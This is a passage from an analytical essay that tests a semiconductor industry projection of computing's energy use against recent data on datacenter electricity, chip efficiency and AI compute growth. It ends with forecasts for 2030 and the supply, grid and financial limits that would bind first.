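The earlier example, in which chips become ten times faster and a hundred times more numerous, corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2. On these assumptions, a modest correction to SRC's method moves the crossing into the next century.

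### If chips stop improving

The dates in the table assume that the energy per transition falls by a third every year, but at that rate it would reach the Landauer limit by about 2037. In 2016, Drew Wingard of the chip company Sonics found it reassuring that the 2015 benchmark was seven orders of magnitude above that limit. The gap is about half as many orders of magnitude when measured from the Decadal Plan's chip-level figure.

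Practical limits will probably come earlier. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) combines the energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage, and estimates that chips made with CMOS, the standard technology, can become only about 200 times more efficient. If energy per transition kept falling by a third a year and this limit applied to it, chips would reach the limit by about 2036. After that, energy use would grow as fast as transitions. If computing still grew by 52 percent a year, it would need all the world's energy by about 2040 with SRC's exponent and by about 2053 with Rowen's, so correcting the exponent would delay that point by only 13 years.

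How fast demand grows, and how long chips can keep up with it, therefore matter more than the choice of exponent. Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, stressed that more computing does not necessarily use more energy, because the outcome depends on how quickly efficiency improves. But Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, argued that computing is already highly optimised and that demand is likely to outpace efficiency at some point, perhaps by a wide margin, though they gave no date.

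Rowen's objections don't show that efficiency will keep up. Even if energy use rises only in proportion to computing, efficiency must double every 20 months to keep energy use level when computing grows by 52 percent a year. If efficiency doubled every two years, as the Department of Energy is targeting, energy use would still grow by about 7 percent a year.

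## What energy data and compute forecasts show

The accuracy of SRC's projection depends on how fast computing's energy use has grown since 2018 and how far efficiency gains have offset the growth in demand.

### Has energy use doubled every three years?

Doubling SRC's 2018 figure of 10^18 joules every three years gives 4×10^18 joules in 2024, or about 1,100 terawatt-hours. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimated that all computing used about 6 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, 3 percent more than in 2024, so 6 percent of the 2024 total is roughly 1,700 terawatt-hours. For datacenters alone, the IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*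 that consumption was 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 percent from 2024.

| Estimate | Terawatt-hours | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| SRC's base and growth rate | 1,100 in 2024 | Switching inside general-purpose processors |
| Koomey | About 1,700 in 2024 | All computing, with network equipment |
| IEA | About 415 in 2024, 485 in 2025 | Datacenters only |

SRC's total is of the right order of magnitude, but the three totals cover such different things that a twofold difference in either direction means little. Power use outside the chip matters a lot. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, multiplies the rated power of AI chips by 2.5 to get the power of a whole datacenter.

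Growth is a better test because an omission that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out. *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (Pinto, Brockway and colleagues, 2026) estimates the electricity used by the world's desktops, laptops, smartphones, supercomputers and datacenters from 1975 to 2022, for most devices by multiplying the number in use by power draw and hours of use. Over the whole period, consumption grew by 24.4 percent a year, doubling every 3.2 years, which is nearly SRC's rate. But almost all of that growth came before 2010. Consumption was 426 terawatt-hours in 2010, 486 in 2013, 403 in 2018 and 415 in 2021. It rose by 3 percent between 2018 and 2021, when at SRC's rate it would have doubled.

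SRC's three-year doubling therefore describes half a century of computing well, but the trend had ended about ten years before the Decadal Plan came out. SRC's main error was overestimating growth in demand. Its figures imply that the number of instructions computers execute worldwide grows by about 52 percent a year, while the number they execute per joule grows by about 21 percent. Pinto and colleagues found that efficiency rose slightly faster, by 24 percent a year from 2013 to 2022. The information that computers processed grew by only about 28 percent a year after 2018.

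Their count leaves out AI and cryptocurrency, and AI has changed the most since. The IEA estimated that electricity use in AI-focused datacenters rose by 50 percent in 2025. Our World in Data attributes 155 of the year's 485 terawatt-hours of datacenter use to AI-focused sites, so they accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Even so, total datacenter use grew by 17 percent, a rate that doubles it only every 4.4 years, and datacenters account for about a quarter of computing's electricity use on Koomey's figures. If the other three-quarters did not change, computing's total use grew by about 4 percent.

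Estimates of the current level of datacenter electricity use also differ. McCarthy (2026) reported the Energy Institute's estimate that American datacenters used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, almost 40 percent of the world total. That implies a world total of around 800 terawatt-hours, over 60 percent above the IEA's estimate. The gap equals about three years of growth, and any extrapolation from a single year's figure carries that uncertainty.

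### Has efficiency kept pace with demand?

For most of the 2010s it did. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published in *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues found that the world's datacenters used only about 6 percent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, while their computing output grew about 6.5-fold. Servers had improved, and operators had moved work out of small, half-idle server rooms into large cloud datacenters that spent less on cooling. (Pinto and colleagues took most of their datacenter figures for these years from this work, so they don't independently confirm it.)

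Some of those savings, such as those from companies closing their own server rooms, could be made only once. In the United States, the flat period ended soon afterwards. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that datacenters' share of the country's electricity use rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023, a rate of doubling about every four years.

Chip efficiency has improved more slowly than it once did. Koomey found that the energy efficiency of computers at full load doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. Pinto and colleagues found a similar slowdown in personal computers, to a doubling roughly every three years. AI chips have improved faster, by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That rate doubles their efficiency every two years, which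 matches the Department of Energy's target. Epoch AI found in *AI energy use* that demand for computing is still growing faster than efficiency.

Efficiency per task has improved faster still. The IEA found that better software and hardware have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the 50 percent rise in electricity use in 2025 would have allowed about 15 times as many tasks. But many people moved to generating video and running agents on long jobs, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as a simple text reply. SRC's general claim that demand eventually outpaces efficiency fits AI since about 2023 much better than it fitted the computing SRC was measuring.

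### Turning computing into energy

A forecast of computing can be converted into a forecast of energy with one division. Energy used is the amount of computing divided by the computing done per joule, so the growth factors divide in the same way:

growth in energy = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency

The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power needed to run that stock grows about 2.1-fold a year (3 ÷ 1.4), doubling every 11 months. By November 2026, the latest year's growth in computing capacity had slowed slightly to 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With the same efficiency improvement, power would grow 1.9-fold a year.

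Separate measurements of computing and power provide a check on the efficiency figure. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing from the datacenter power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest single site in the world, where computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2024 and power has doubled every ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the leading machines of earlier years.

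| Measured | Computing, growth per year | Power, growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | About 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| Largest single datacenter, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.4 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.25 |

The ratios are close enough to 1.4 for a rough forecast. But the method gives the power needed to run every chip at once, rather than actual consumption. That power requirement roughly doubled in 2025, while the IEA's estimate of the electricity used in AI-focused datacenters rose by half. Delays in installing chips don't explain the gap, because a constant delay shifts growth later without changing its rate. The chips may be running further below their rated power, or many of them may be in buildings that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of the newest "AI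 factories" more than tripled in 18 months, which is also about a doubling each year. Until someone reconciles these figures, a range of 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold annual growth is safer than either end.

The efficiency measure also has to use the same units as the computing forecast. A forecast in operations needs operations per joule, which improve 1.4-fold a year. Using the tenfold improvement per task would wrongly show energy use falling steeply instead of growing. Forecasts of AI output need another conversion. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing provided nearly 1.8 times as much agent capacity.

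*Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* splits efficiency into hardware, algorithms and datacenter overheads, and assumes that gains in each slow over time. Holding the efficiency gain constant at 1.4 is simpler, and over five years the difference probably matters less than the uncertainty about demand.

The division also works backwards, which may be its best use: it shows how much computing an energy forecast allows for.

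| Path for AI's energy, 2025 to 2030 | Energy, growth per year | Computing it allows, growth per year | Computing in 2030 against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, as the IEA projects | 1.25-fold | 1.7-fold | 16 times |
| Grows by half each year, as in 2025 | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 41 times |
| Computing keeps tripling each year | 2.1-fold | 3-fold | 243 times |

In the IEA's central projection, AI's energy use doubles almost exactly every three years. The projection implies that the growth of AI computing will soon slow sharply, from about threefold a year to well under twofold.

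### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA expects datacenters to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. That is close to its 2025 projection, despite a surge in investment, because equipment shortages have made the faster near-term scenarios less likely. American forecasters have raised their figures. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that datacenters could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Its previous edition gave a range of 6.7 to 12.0 percent for 2028. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives a range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that is 60 percent higher than in its earlier scenarios.

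Sceptics of forecasts of rapid growth in computing's electricity use can point to past overestimates. Anders Andrae, one of the most widely cited forecasters in the field, tied datacenters' consumption to the growth of network traffic. His expected scenario reached 624 terawatt-hours for computing devices in 2021, and Pinto and colleagues put the actual figure at 415. Koomey regards such overestimation as a habit that goes back decades, and advises regulators to check "amazing factoids" about computing before repeating them. The present boom adds another reason for doubt, because developers may file requests to connect the same datacenter in several places, and utilities that add up the requests will count it more than once.

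Demand has also grown less evenly than headlines suggest. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) showed that it had grown significantly in recent years in only one of four Ohio utility areas. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet argued that many recent assessments of AI lack rigour and that all the effects of deploying it are deeply uncertain. This uncertainty justifies wide forecast ranges but gives no particular reason to expect the low end.

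In 2025, the consultancy London Economics offered a firmer check, based on the supply of chips. It calculated that the growth then projected for American datacenters would need about 90 percent of the world's new chips, though the United States accounted for less than half of demand. Newer figures make this check less reassuring. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, and by the division above, about 16 gigawatts of that was added in 2025 alone. Five more years at the same rate would bring the world total to about 110 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI datacenters could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If they had half the world's chips, manufacturers would have to average about twice their 2025 output, measured in gigawatts.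 That rate is demanding, but chip sales have recently been growing fast enough to reach it.

Those who expect rapid growth can also point to unmet demand. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI reported that demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent. According to the IEA, the large AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue of a year earlier. The forecasters now raising their figures are also not habitual alarmists. Sarah Smith, first author of the 2026 Berkeley Lab report, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that found datacenters' energy use nearly flat.

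Marshall (2026) reported in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that datacenters now use roughly 4.5 percent of the country's electricity. That is barely more than Berkeley Lab's figure for 2023, so either the share has hardly changed or the lab has revised its starting point. Reaching 11.8 percent by 2030 would take much faster growth than those two figures show.

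### Which limits bind first

Our World in Data estimates that AI used 0.1 to 0.2 percent of primary energy worldwide in 2025. If the stock of AI computing kept tripling every year, AI would need all of the world's primary energy by the mid-2030s. At the 50 percent growth the IEA measured for 2025, it would reach that point in the early 2040s. A naive extrapolation from AI alone therefore gives a date close to SRC's, but it is no better a forecast than SRC's because several other limits would come first.

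Chip supply is the tightest constraint at the moment. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, developed in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list memory and advanced packaging (the joining of chips and memory into one unit) among bottlenecks with a timeline of roughly two to six years. Epoch AI found that the power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing quickly, but that their computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

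The other bottlenecks on the IEA's list are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. These limits are local, so a utility with a few very large sites can run short of capacity while its neighbours have plenty, even though datacenters accounted for less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use in 2025. Developers can get round a slow grid connection by burning gas on site, and Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt datacenter that xAI brought online in 122 days. The IEA calculated that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the datacenter's demand, which raises its cost, and it expects such plants to supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. If AI computing kept tripling, AI's extra demand at full load would exceed the world's annual growth in electricity supply by 2028.

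Money would run short at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and datacenters will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so tripling the computing installed each year would multiply annual spending by about 2.3. By 2029, spending would exceed $12 trillion, more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI found that the biggest cloud companies were already on course to be spending more on capital projects by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations bring in, and the IEA expects the pace of building to depend on sentiment in the capital markets. However, Epoch AI does not think finance will be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies.

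The price of electricity matters less than Rowen's petrol analogy suggests. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, a rough cost of $25 billion for each of the 16 gigawatts of AI capacity added. Running a gigawatt for a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs under $900 million, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, even at twice the price. The cost of hardware would stop AI from reaching world energy production. At $25 billion per gigawatt, enough datacenters to use all the energy projected for 2040 would cost about $680 trillion, more than six years of the world's current output, and their owners would have to replace the chips every few years.
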